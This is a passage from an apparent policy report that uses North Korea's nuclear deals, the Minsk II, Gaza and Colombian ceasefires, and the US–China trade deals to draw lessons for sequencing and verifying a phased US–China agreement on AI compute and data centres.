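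North Korea kept the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, which needs no reactor and which inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. North Korea denied this, but in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant. It had complied where inspectors were watching while buying centrifuge technology elsewhere. The United States and its partners had also delivered oil late and fallen years behind schedule on the reactors, so North Korea could say that it was hedging against their failure to deliver.

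After the accusation, the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and restarted the small reactor two months later. It could have resumed building the large reactors in 1995, but they decayed so badly during the freeze that it never finished them. They might have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, so their loss was probably the agreement's most valuable result.

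### Sixty days, a cooling tower and a refusal

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Four months later it reached a new agreement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The Six-Party Talks' *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) adopted the principle of "action for action" and set out a first phase of 60 days:

- North Korea would shut down and seal Yongbyon, readmit IAEA inspectors and discuss a list of its nuclear programmes.
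- The other countries would begin delivering energy aid worth 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil.
- The United States would begin the process of removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and would open talks on full diplomatic relations.

Up to 950,000 more tons would follow in the next phase, when North Korea would disable its facilities and declare all its nuclear programmes, so the first phase carried only 5% of the aid. A dispute over money frozen in a Macau bank delayed the first phase by about three months, but North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007. In October the six governments confirmed in the Six-Party Talks' *Second Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* that the first phase was complete, and North Korea agreed to disable three facilities at Yongbyon. It had until the end of the year to do this and declare its programmes, while the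 United States met its own commitments "in parallel", according to NCNK's *Six Party Talks, October 2007* (2007).

| Step | What North Korea did | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down and seal Yongbyon | Completed in July 2007 | That a known reactor was off, which satellites could largely confirm |
| Disable three facilities | Completed most of the work | That restarting them would take perhaps a year |
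| Hand over operating records | Gave about 18,000 pages in May 2008 | Part of the reactor's history |
| Declare its programmes | Did so in June 2008, six months late | What North Korea was willing to admit |
| Demolish the cooling tower | Did so on 27 June 2008 | Almost nothing |
| Let inspectors take samples | Refused to promise this in writing | How much plutonium it had really made |

A country can make an irreversible concession and still give up very little, as North Korea did when it demolished the cooling tower. Foreign television crews filmed the demolition, and the American government helped pay for it. But North Korea had already shut down the reactor, and when it restarted the reactor in 2013, it used river water for cooling instead.

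American laboratories found traces of highly enriched uranium on the operating records North Korea had supplied, but North Korea's declaration covered plutonium and not enrichment. The United States therefore wanted a written protocol that would let inspectors take samples and visit undeclared sites. It delayed removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and North Korea then stopped disabling Yongbyon and began to undo the work.

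In October 2008 American negotiators returned from Pyongyang believing they had reached an understanding, much of it unwritten, that allowed inspectors to take samples. Washington then removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea later said it had agreed only to site visits, documents and interviews, and talks in December ended without a verification protocol. In April 2009 it expelled the inspectors again, and in May it tested a second bomb.

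The refusal suggests that North Korea never meant to disarm, especially since it knew what samples had revealed in 1992, but does not prove it. The 2007 agreements did not mention samples, so North Korean officials could complain that Washington had brought forward a demand from a later phase. Kim Jong Il, the country's leader, had also apparently suffered a stroke in August, and nobody outside the country knew who was making decisions.

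### Applying the choices to AI

Inspection of the most revealing facts came late in three of these four sequences. By the time North Korea refused to allow sampling, the other countries had supplied most of the roughly 750,000 tons of fuel, or its equivalent, that they ever delivered. If they had demanded one sample at the end of the first 60 days, they might have learned as much after supplying only 50,000 tons. But North Korea might also have abandoned the agreement, and the world would have lost nearly two years in which Yongbyon produced no plutonium.

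A small version of the revealing step may avoid some of that risk. In the first phase of an AI agreement, each government could exclude a few military sites, then let the other choose one building missing from the host's list of data centres and send two inspectors there for a day. If either government refused, neither would have given up much yet.

The size of the instalments affects when a government is most tempted to cheat. By 18 June 2014 Iran had received 87% of its $4.2 billion and stood to lose only $550 million by cheating, apart from the much larger benefits available in the next phase. If instalments are equal, a government has less to lose by cheating as the last one approaches. Governments that disclose their AI data centres in batches could therefore make the last batch the largest, though the smaller early batches would then be easier for an exploitative government to honour.

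The two sides can act at the same time or take turns. The interim deal with Iran did both. Much of it took effect for both sides on 20 January 2014, and Iran then received payments after diluting enriched uranium. When both sides act at once, neither government has to go first, while taking turns lets each see a result before it gives more. In an AI agreement, both governments could deposit sealed declarations of their computing power with a third country, which would open them together.

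Reversible concessions limit the damage from a mistake about the other side, but an exploitative state also gives up little by making them. Published model weights cannot be recalled, and neither can a testing technique once a rival's engineers have understood it. But a government can cut off a live feed of data-centre readings within minutes, and the old readings the rival keeps soon go out of date. Grossi told the IAEA's board in September 2026 that the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier, and a uranium stockpile changes far more slowly than a country's stock of AI chips.

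The 1994 freeze on North Korea's reactors became harder to reverse each year because the abandoned concrete decayed. But a pause in AI development would probably become easier to break the longer it lasted, as in Gan's model.

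## Writing the conditions for moving on: lessons from ceasefires

The talks with North Korea broke down in 2008 over sampling, which the written agreements did not mention. Negotiators can prevent some disputes like this by writing a clear condition for moving to the next phase. Ceasefires are useful examples because mediators often write such conditions in a hurry, while the parties are still fighting, and the flaws show up quickly.

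### The drafters' choices

| Choice | Advantage | How a party in bad faith could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Move on at a fixed date | Nobody can dispute the calendar | Do the minimum and wait |
| Move on after an event | Nobody gains just by waiting | Delay the event, or deny that it happened |
| Move on automatically | Neither side can raise its price | Meet the letter of the test and cheat later |
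| Move on by fresh agreement | Each side can use what it has learned | Demand more, or never agree |
| Let the parties judge | Neither has to trust an outsider | Veto the finding |
| Let a third party judge | A decision is possible when the parties disagree | Put pressure on the judge |

Suppose an AI agreement said that a limit on training compute would take effect once inspectors had visited ten data centres in each country. Either government could postpone the limit indefinitely by refusing the inspectors visas. Under contract law, a party that prevents a condition from being met usually cannot use that failure to avoid its own obligations. An AI agreement could similarly bar a government from using visits it refused as a reason to delay the limit.

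Drafters also have to specify what happens if no decision is reached. Under the "snapback" in the Iran agreement, for example, the governments that wanted to keep sanctions suspended had to win a vote. If the second phase of an AI agreement began automatically unless a panel found a breach, a government that wanted to stop would have to persuade the panel.

Some rules must also stay in force while the parties negotiate the next phase. These interim terms work best if each side likes them better than a breakdown but less than the next phase. A side that prefers the interim terms to the next phase has reason to prolong the talks, and a side that prefers a breakdown has reason to walk out.

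### Elections or the border: Minsk II

In 2014 fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine between the Ukrainian army and Russian-backed separatists. On 12 February 2015 negotiators in Minsk signed a 13-point agreement, known as Minsk II, to end it. PA-X's *Package of Measures for the Implementation of the Minsk Agreements (Minsk II)* (2015) lists Russia's ambassador among the signatories. But the text gave Russia no obligations by name, and Moscow always said it was a mediator and not a party.

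The *Package of Measures for the Implementation of the Minsk Agreements* (2015) set out fairly clear early steps. Both sides would cease fire on 15 February and withdraw their heavy weapons "by equal distances" ("The World and Japan" Database). Talks about local elections in the separatist areas would start the day after the withdrawal, according to Kyiv Post. Even so, Russian-backed forces captured the town of Debaltseve within days of the ceasefire.

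The main dispute was about point 9, on returning control of the border with Russia to Ukraine. In the translation by the news agency UNIAN, this "should begin on the first day after the local elections" and end after a full political settlement. It also depended on a constitutional reform giving the separatist areas more autonomy, which Ukraine had to agree with their representatives. The separatists could therefore delay the return of the border by blocking the reform.

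Russia read point 9 literally and wanted elections first. Ukraine relied on point 10, which required foreign troops to leave and illegal groups to disarm but set no date, and on point 12, which required the elections to meet international standards. Ukraine argued that no election could meet those standards while armed men ran the area and Russia could send in more across an open border.

The Russian order would have let the separatists hold the elections in towns they policed, and Russia could have kept supplying them until Ukraine had changed its constitution. The Ukrainian order would have returned the border to Kyiv first, and Kyiv could then have put off elections and autonomy. Each side wanted the other to give up its main leverage first. A cooperative government in either position might have refused, so the refusals were weak evidence of bad faith. Russia's denial that it had any troops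 in eastern Ukraine was stronger evidence, because it let Moscow claim it had nothing to withdraw under point 10 of Minsk II.

Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed that the autonomy law take effect provisionally on election day, and permanently if observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found the vote fair. This would let a third party decide whether the law became permanent, and it removed one dispute about the order of steps. Ukraine accepted the proposal in 2019, but the proposal did not settle who would control the border on election day. The elections never took place, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

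An AI agreement could have the same flaw if one article required governments to declare their computing power before inspections, while another let a government withhold its declaration until inspectors had met its security standards. The simplest precaution is to put every step in one numbered sequence and state that this sequence overrides the rest of the text.

### The Gaza ceasefire of January 2025

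In January 2025, Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, agreed to a three-phase ceasefire in the war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Most of the agreement's detail was in the first phase. USIP's *Israel, Hamas Reach Gaza Cease-fire Deal* noted at the time that the agreement left the harder problems to later negotiations.

| Date in 2025 | What the agreement planned | What happened |
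|---|---|---|
| 19 January | A 42-day first phase begins | It began on time |
| 3 February | Talks on the second phase begin | No serious talks began |
| 22 February | The parties have agreed its terms | They had not |
| 1 March | The first phase ends | Hamas had returned 33 Israeli hostages, eight of them dead |
| 2 March | | Israel stopped aid from entering Gaza |
| 18 March | | Israel resumed large-scale bombing |

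The plan set how many prisoners Israel would free for different groups of hostages. For example, according to Charter 97's *Israel Publishes Full Text Of Hamas Agreement*, Israel would free 110 prisoners for nine sick or wounded hostages, and would also release 1,000 Gazans it had detained during the war. In total, Israel released about 1,900 Palestinians.

The agreement did contain holding terms. The National's *Full text of the Israel-Hamas ceasefire agreement* (2025) shows that the first-phase arrangements would continue "so long as the negotiations" on the second phase were ongoing, and that the guarantors, Qatar, Egypt and the United States, would work to keep the parties talking. According to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the guarantors also promised to help ensure that both sides carried out all three phases.

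But the text did not specify who would decide whether negotiations were ongoing. In early March, Israel backed an American proposal to extend the truce by about six weeks in return for half of the remaining hostages. Hamas refused and demanded the second phase, which was supposed to end the war. Israel blamed Hamas for rejecting the extension, while Hamas said Israel had never seriously negotiated the second phase. The United States, one of the guarantors, supported Israel's return to war.

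Israel's and Hamas's aims had conflicted from the start. USIP pointed out that Hamas meant to keep its last hostages until Israel withdrew completely, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had promised to fight until Hamas could no longer govern or make war. After the last scheduled exchange, the holding terms gave Hamas a truce while it kept 59 hostages, perhaps 24 of them alive. Israel got no more hostages back under those terms, and one of Netanyahu's coalition partners had threatened to bring down the government unless the war resumed. The government therefore seems to have preferred a breakdown to the holding terms.

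Small exchanges during the second-phase talks might have made waiting more acceptable to Israel. An AI agreement could similarly require first-phase inspections to continue every month until the parties agreed on the next phase. Each government would then keep receiving something it valued, and would lose it by walking out.

### The October deal and the roadmap of 2026

The White House published a 20-point plan to end the war on 29 September 2025, and the parties signed its first phase on 9 October, according to EBU Spotlight's *UN Security Council backs Trump's plan for 'New Gaza'* (2025). The Washington Institute's *Overview* reports that Hamas returned 20 living hostages and, over time, 28 bodies. In exchange, Israel freed 250 prisoners serving life sentences and 1,700 Gazans, allowed more aid in and withdrew its troops to a "Yellow Line" inside Gaza.

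The second phase was meant to bring Hamas's disarmament, a new Palestinian administration, an international force and further Israeli withdrawals. International Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026) says that the original text left the scope and order of these steps open, so the parties haggled over them for months.

On 30 July 2026 the Board of Peace, the Trump-chaired body that oversees the plan, announced a roadmap that Hamas had accepted. Center for Israel Education (2026) reproduces it with official notes. Each phase would begin only after "verified completion" of the one before, whatever the date. A committee drawn from the guarantors, the Board and the international force would certify completion. Hamas's disarmament would be "linked to an Israeli withdrawal, in phases".

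On paper this condition was much better than the January one, but it had several weaknesses:

- "Linked" could mean that Israel would withdraw a little after each step of disarmament or only after the last. On 3 August, four days after announcing the roadmap, the Board said that Israel would withdraw only once disarmament was complete, as Crisis Group reports. An earlier draft had been clearer, with disarmament in one area followed by a partial withdrawal, according to the Center for Israel Education.
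- The parties had 14 days to write a timetable, counted from the day that all of them approved the roadmap. Netanyahu rejected it on 9 August, so the 14 days never started.
- Disarmament could begin only after the new administration and the international force had entered Gaza, and both needed Israel's cooperation.
- The Board's own members would help judge compliance, but the Board had changed its account of the terms after meeting one of the parties.

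In August the American envoy Jared Kushner gave Hamas 60 to 90 days to start handing over its weapons. The 90-day limit passed in mid-November with Hamas still armed. By then Josh Gruenbaum, an adviser to the Board of Peace, was blaming Israel for the delay because it had not signed the agreement that the international force needed before it could deploy. The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework* reports both his criticism and the Board's insistence that the roadmap explicitly puts full disarmament before any withdrawal, although the published text does not.

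Each side also accuses the other of breaking the first phase. Israel has taken more territory beyond the Yellow Line. Its strikes have killed more than 1,400 Palestinians since the ceasefire began, according to Gaza's health ministry, and attacks in Gaza have killed five Israeli soldiers (AP, *A US-brokered ceasefire was supposed to end the war in Gaza*, 2026).

On 29 November Israel's government approved the entry of 4,000 foreign troops into Gaza in early 2027, according to ynet's *לידיעת הממשלה החדשה: עזה לא מחכה* (2026). CBS News' *Under U.S. pressure, Israel clears "initial pilot" peacekeeping force to enter Gaza* (2026) calls the force an "initial pilot". AP (2026) reported that Hamas responded by calling for a "genuine ceasefire". Hamas still refuses to disarm. The deployment would remove one obstacle to the ceasefire's second phase, which has not begun after almost fourteen months.

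The quick exchange of hostages and prisoners in October 2025 saved lives, but it gave little evidence of whether either side would carry out the next phase. Hamas could return the hostages while planning to keep its weapons, and Israel could free prisoners while planning to keep its troops in Gaza.

### Colombia's early steps

The Colombian government and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army, had been at war for nearly fifty years when they opened peace talks in 2012. For the first two years they negotiated without a lasting ceasefire. FARC declared a unilateral ceasefire in December 2014, and in March 2015 President Juan Manuel Santos suspended air strikes on its camps for a month.

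In March the two sides also agreed to clear landmines together. They started in the hamlet of El Orejón. Guerrillas showed army engineers where the mines might be, and Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation, led the project. In July a mine killed one of the soldiers, but the work continued.

The truce nearly collapsed. In April, FARC fighters killed 11 soldiers, and Santos resumed the bombing. An air strike in May killed 26 guerrillas, and FARC ended its ceasefire. On 12 July the two sides tried again. FARC would stop its attacks from 20 July, the government would scale down its operations in response, and both would review the results after four months. This time the truce largely held until a full bilateral ceasefire began in August 2016.

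Revealing the mines at El Orejón was evidence of FARC's good faith because guerrillas use mines to protect their positions, so a group that planned to keep fighting would lose more by revealing them than one that planned to stop. But El Orejón was only one hamlet, so FARC did not risk much there. The truce was stronger evidence, because FARC had to restrain thousands of fighters across the country for over a year, while the army could have used the time to prepare an offensive. It also showed whether FARC's leaders could control their own units, a question the April attack had made urgent.

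The four-month review also helped. It gave Santos a date when he could leave the truce without breaking a promise, but it did not end the truce automatically if the talks ran late.

The Colombian government and FARC reached a final peace agreement in November 2016, after voters narrowly rejected an earlier version. The United Nations received and counted FARC's weapons. Fighters were due to finish handing over their personal weapons by the end of May 2017 but took until late June, partly because the government was slow to build their camps. The parties extended the deadline instead of treating the delay as a breach.

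By then the UN had stored 7,132 weapons. Weapons from hidden caches and from the guards at the camps brought the final count to 8,994, according to UN Mission in Colombia's *The UN Mission finalizes activities of neutralization of the FARC-EP armament* (2017). Colombia Reports' *The final UN figures on the destruction of the FARC’s arsenal* (2017) adds that the UN disposed of more than 38,000 kg of explosives. It also counts at least 1,358 caches, about 50% more than first estimated. Since the UN relied on former guerrillas to find the caches, the higher number suggests poor records more than an attempt to hide weapons.

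### Who broke the truce?

Researchers call people who try to wreck a peace process, often by breaking a truce, "spoilers". They may belong to a rival armed group, but they may also be officials or fighters on one of the negotiating sides. On 31 August 2015, Ukraine's parliament gave its first approval to the constitutional reform that Minsk II required. During the session, someone in a nationalist crowd outside threw a grenade that killed four guardsmen, and parliament never held the final vote on the reform.

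Spoilers are most powerful when moving on requires perfect calm. In 2001 the Israeli prime minister, Ariel Sharon, insisted on seven days of complete quiet before moving to the next stage of a ceasefire plan. Any gunman could restart the count. Sharon dropped the demand in March 2002.

An attack also makes each side wonder whether the other's leaders allowed it. In 2002 Kydd and the political scientist Barbara Walter argued that attacks do the most damage when those leaders seem strong enough to have prevented them. Suppose trust is 0.50 and a spoiler tries to attack (the figures are invented). If the leaders are strong, the attack succeeds 20% of the time when they are cooperative and 60% of the time when they are exploitative, so a successful attack lowers trust to 0.25. If the leaders are weak, the rates are 70% and 80%, and trust falls only to about 0.47.

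Monitors can rarely read a leader's mind, but they can look for several kinds of evidence:

- whether the attackers took orders, money or weapons from the party;
- whether attacks follow a pattern, such as rising just before each deadline;
- whether the party condemned the attack, arrested those responsible and let investigators in.

The last is often the most useful, because a party can control its response even if it could not have prevented the attack. In October 2025, an attack in Rafah, in southern Gaza, killed two Israeli soldiers. Hamas said it had lost contact with its fighters there, and Trump suggested that Hamas's leaders might not have been involved. Israel blamed Hamas and bombed Gaza, killing more than 40 people, but then returned to the ceasefire. No neutral team was in place to investigate.

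Local gangs make the problem harder. Crisis Group says that some operate with Israeli support, and that Hamas cites them as a reason to keep its small arms. The July roadmap therefore requires the gangs to disarm too.

The monitors' mandate matters as much as their skill. OSCE monitors in Ukraine recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. Their mandate was to report what they saw, not to say who was responsible, so each side could cite the total against the other.

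In Colombia, officers from the government, FARC and the UN investigated incidents together. On 6 August 2017, during the operation to recover FARC's weapons caches, gunfire injured a police officer in a clash with what the UN Mission in Colombia called an "unidentified armed group". The UN did not blame FARC without evidence, and the operation continued.

### Spoilers in an AI agreement

During the first phase of an AI agreement, an American or Chinese company might secretly train a model past an agreed limit, a contractor might leak the other country's list of data centres, or an unknown attacker might break into a laboratory. Any of them could have a motive to stop the agreement from reaching its main phase. A company might lose business under that phase, an official might think the agreement dangerous, and a third country might prefer the United States and China to remain rivals.

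By Kydd and Walter's reasoning, the same breach may damage trust in one government more than in the other. American officials tend to assume that Beijing can control Chinese companies, so they might see a Chinese company's breach as government policy. Washington could more plausibly say it had not known what an American company was doing, though Chinese officials might not believe it.

A breach by a company is probably the easiest case to judge, because the company's government can order it to stop. The agreement could give that government a few days to halt the training run, preserve the records and let inspectors see them. The breach would be weak evidence of bad faith if the government did all this, but if it protected the company, the other side could reasonably treat the breach as the government's own.

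Leaks are harder to trace. Each government could vary a few harmless details between copies of its declaration, so that a leaked version would show which copy it came from. That would still not reveal whether an official had leaked the copy or a hacker had stolen it.

Unattributed attacks are the most dangerous, because a victim may retaliate before anyone knows who was responsible. If the July attack had hit a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might well have suspected the US government for the five days before OpenAI's admission. Attackers can also plant false evidence. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics left clues pointing to North Korea, and American prosecutors did not charge them until 2020.

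A rule that allowed the next phase to begin only after 90 days without an attack would be a mistake. If outsiders caused an average of one serious attack every 90 days, at random, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one in any 90-day period, even if both governments complied perfectly. The condition should instead depend on whether each government, after an attack, reports what it knows, preserves the evidence and answers a joint team's questions by a set date. The first-phase inspections should continue while the team works, so that an attacker cannot stop them.

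## Judging a shortfall: the US–China trade deals

A government may fall short of a promise because it was unwilling to keep it, was unable to, or read the text differently from its partner. Only unwillingness is bad faith, but the partner usually sees only the shortfall. In January 2020 the United States and China signed "Phase One" of a trade deal. China fell far short of its main promise, the two governments never agreed on why, and no second phase followed.

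### What China promised and what it bought

The United States and China had been raising tariffs on each other's goods since 2018. In the *Phase One Agreement* (2020), China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. It also promised to change its rules on intellectual property, technology transfer, food imports and finance. The United States halved a tariff on $110 billion of Chinese goods and dropped plans for new tariffs, but kept tariffs on about $360 billion of goods as leverage, according to *Read the full U.S.-China 'Phase 1' trade agreement* (Freking and Wiseman, 2020).

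The economist Chad Bown kept the best-known tally and published his final count in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022).

| Category | Extra purchases promised | Share of the full commitment China bought |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% |
| Farm goods | $32.0 billion | 83% |
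| Total | $200 billion | 57% |

The full commitment, including purchases at the 2017 rate, was $502.4 billion. China bought $288.8 billion, which was $13.6 billion less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) gives larger totals, with more than $535 billion promised and a shortfall of more than $217 billion, but the share bought is similar, at about 59%.

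### Unable, unwilling or reading another clause

There is good evidence that China could not have met the targets. *Unappreciated hazards of the US-China phase one deal* (Bown, 2020), published six days after the signing, called them unrealistic. American energy companies had told the Trump administration that they lacked the capacity to supply so much. Then the pandemic cut travel by 90%, and travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China. Regulators had also grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and aircraft sales reached only 18% of their target.

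Other evidence suggests that Beijing did not try very hard. China's total goods imports held steady in 2020 and grew 31% in 2021, so weak demand cannot explain the whole shortfall. The deal let China keep its retaliatory tariffs, which discouraged private companies from buying American goods. American regulators cleared the 737 MAX to fly in November 2020, but Chinese regulators took until December 2021 to tell airlines what changes the plane needed. The delay may have been meant to put pressure on Washington, or it may have been ordinary caution about an aircraft that had crashed twice.

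Even the successes are hard to interpret. Pork sales beat expectations because swine fever had hit Chinese farms, and corn and wheat sales rose after China began to comply with a World Trade Organization ruling. Products covered by the deal did better than those outside it, but Beijing may have shifted purchases to them from other American goods.

The text could also be read two ways. One paragraph required China to "ensure" the purchases, while under another, buyers would act on commercial considerations. When Australia asked about the farm target at the World Trade Organization in 2021, China cited commercial considerations and the pandemic, according to Opportimes (2025).

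A target that almost nobody could meet is a very poor test of good faith. Suppose a willing Chinese government had a 5% chance of reaching $200 billion and an unwilling one had none. An observer who began 50% confident that the government was willing would still be about 49% confident after it missed the target. Bown sees "some degree of bad faith on both sides" in signing such a promise, which seems fair.

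China could have made its position clearer at the time. The deal required the two governments to consult if an unforeseeable event delayed compliance, but China does not seem to have formally invoked this clause. A government that wants to keep a promise but can't has good reason to say so early and offer a substitute.

### Rules with a date and rules without one

China carried out some of the rule changes much better. It had to let American companies fully own securities, fund management and futures businesses by 1 April 2020, and it met that deadline. In 2021 JPMorgan became the first foreign bank to own all of its Chinese securities business. Lifting the ownership limits was a single act with a set date, and the Chinese government could do it alone. It was also fairly easy for Beijing, which had already planned to lift the last of these limits in December 2020.

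Other rules were vaguer. China had to set up procedures allowing "effective and expeditious action" against websites selling pirated goods, and two honest governments could easily disagree about what counts as effective. Bown thought the commitments on farm barriers, intellectual property and finance were worth keeping. USTR alleged in 2025 that China had apparently failed to honour its promises in all these areas, though its notice gave no examples.

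### A dispute procedure with no judge

*The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) reproduces the procedure for complaints:

1. The complaining government sends an appeal to an office of the government it accuses, which assesses the complaint.
2. If officials cannot settle it, it goes to deputy ministers and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier.
3. If they fail too, the complaining government may suspend an obligation or take another "proportionate" measure.
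4. The accused government may not retaliate if it thinks this measure was taken in good faith. If it thinks the measure was taken in bad faith, its remedy is to leave the agreement.

The gradual escalation was sensible. But no neutral body would establish the facts, so each government could decide for itself whether the other had broken the deal. At the last step, an accused government could only accept a penalty or end the whole agreement.

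Neither government is publicly known to have completed the procedure, though officials may have used its early stages, since appeals were confidential. In October 2025 Washington opened an investigation of China's compliance under Section 301, a US law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Baker Botts' *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025) describes as surprising the notice's failure to mention the deal's own procedure. The investigation began almost four years after the purchasing period ended and a day before a new round of trade talks, so Chinese officials could reasonably have taken it for a bargaining move.

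### Why there was no Phase Two

Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, said at the signing that further talks would depend on how China carried out the first phase. But the agreement contained no written condition for moving to the next phase, so nobody had settled whether buying 57% or 90% of the promised goods and services would be enough.

By July 2020 Trump was saying that the pandemic had badly damaged relations and that he was not thinking about a second phase. Biden's administration kept most of the tariffs and pressed China to keep its existing promises, but did not seek a second phase either.

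The first phase's subject matter was probably the greatest obstacle to testing good faith. Washington had left its main complaint, China's subsidies to its own companies, for the second phase. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Freking and Wiseman that further concessions would require major changes to China's state-dominated economy. Buying soybeans is a poor test of willingness to make such changes, so even if China had complied fully, Washington still would not have known whether it would make them.

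### The truces of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the two governments raised tariffs again, to 145% on most Chinese goods and 125% on American ones. Since then they have relied on temporary truces.

| Truce | Length | What the United States suspended | What China suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025, extended in August | 90 days each time | 24 percentage points of tariffs | The same, plus some other countermeasures |
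| Busan, October 2025 | One year | The same tariffs, port fees, and export controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | The same tariffs, port fees, new rare-earth controls, and measures against some American companies |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two months, to 10 January 2027 | Port fees and the export controls on subsidiaries | Much the same as at Busan |

The Geneva truce was in dispute within three weeks. China had agreed to suspend or remove the countermeasures it had taken since 2 April, but it still required licences to export rare-earth magnets and issued them slowly. Trump accused China of violating the agreement. China complained that the United States had warned companies against using Huawei chips and had restricted sales of chip-design software. American officials could answer that the Geneva statement did not mention export controls.

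Chinese officials may have held up the licences deliberately, lacked the staff to process them, or believed that a licensing system was compatible with the truce. The text set no number of licences and no time limit, either of which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. Negotiators patched up the dispute in London in June.

That autumn the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi met in Busan and suspended most of these measures for a year.

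By May 2026 the US Supreme Court had struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The United States could no longer offer China much by suspending those tariffs, because it had no legal power to impose them, and it began replacing them with new tariffs under Section 301.

At their summit in Beijing that month, the two governments created a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. China also agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028, on top of an earlier soybean pledge, according to the White House statement quoted in Dang's *China will buy at least US$17 billion*. Beijing's announcement referred to expanding "two-way trade", as Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) reports. The Lowy Institute's *Trump-Xi's economic ceasefire holding, just*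 doubted that the new pledges would achieve much, given the record of Phase One.

In September Bessent said China was on course to buy the promised 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Beijing can control the amount of soybeans bought because state-owned companies buy much of China's American soybeans, and price changes cannot distort that amount because the pledge is in tonnes.

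A limit on tariffs has been easier still to judge, and its clarity let China object to a new tariff without treating it as a breach. In July the United States imposed a 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods over forced labour. *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (Xu, 2026) reports that China objected but held off retaliating because Washington had promised to keep its tariffs within 20%. *China opposes possible US tariffs over so-called 'overcapacity'* (China Daily, 2026) describes August reports of a further 7.5% tariff, which would bring the total to exactly 20%.

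### What the short truces have revealed

In November, Washington renewed its suspensions on a Friday and Beijing renewed its own the following Monday, a day before the truce was due to expire. Song Guoyou of Fudan University, quoted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), took this as a sign that both governments were honouring their commitments and building confidence.

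The United States and China were honouring their trade deals, but mostly because breaking them would have hurt. American factories need Chinese rare earths, and Chinese exporters need American customers. Either side can restore its trade restrictions within days, so it loses little by suspending them. Both are also using the truce to become less dependent on each other, China by building up its chip industry and the United States by looking for rare earths elsewhere. A government that planned to abandon the truce in 2028 would behave in much the same way today.

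So the truces have mainly postponed the question of intentions. They were still worthwhile because they stopped a trade war and gave officials practice in settling disputes.

The tariff cuts proposed in September may be more informative, because each country can make them by its own decision. Each proposed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, but two months later neither had done so. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry urged Washington to speed up its internal procedures, but also noted that the United States had excluded these goods from its latest proposed tariffs. If Washington still delays after Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December, it will not be able to attribute the delay to a pandemic or reluctant buyers.

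Rare earths remain harder to judge. According to Wu, the White House said in September that it wanted shipments to return to "appropriate levels", without giving a figure.

### A procedure for AI

The parties to an AI agreement should choose obligations that a government can meet on its own, and measure what the government does, since the outcome may depend on many other people. They should avoid promises like the $200 billion purchase commitment.

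| Hard to judge | Easier to judge |
|---|---|
| Prevent serious AI incidents | Report an incident within 15 days of the developer's discovery |
| Make sure no company exceeds a compute limit | Order a company that exceeds it to stop within three days, and show inspectors the records |
| Make frontier models safer | Hand over the results of agreed tests by a fixed date |

Governments may find AI companies easier to control than traders. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in both countries, compared with 50,000 exporters in the trade war. But it warns that open-weight models are eroding this advantage, because governments cannot easily monitor them after release. Companies also defy governments. The essay mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude. Whether a government orders its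 companies to stop is therefore a better test of its good faith than how those companies behave.

The agreement should also define small and serious breaches before anyone commits one. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Breach | Example | Explanation due | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A declaration up to 30 days late, or a chip count wrong by less than 2% | Within 30 days | None if corrected, but a third in one year counts as serious |
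| Serious | A refused inspection, or an undeclared site with 10,000 advanced chips | Within seven days, with access for inspectors | Delay the next phase and suspend a benefit of similar value |

An explanation should contain something the other side can check. If Beijing says a flood has closed a data centre due for inspection, it can send photographs and offer another site of the same size. A government that was making excuses would be less willing to offer an equally revealing substitute. An independent team could establish the facts without ruling on motives. The Phase One procedure did not provide for such a team.

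Proportionate responses should leave verification intact. If China refused an inspection and the United States refused one in return, both would know less just when they had most reason to worry. The United States could instead withhold part of a deposit or the next part of its site list until China admitted the inspectors.

### When the alarm may be false

Governments sometimes accuse each other of breaches that never happened. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, based partly on a yellow substance found on leaves. Scientists later showed that samples of this "yellow rain" were full of pollen and were probably bee droppings.

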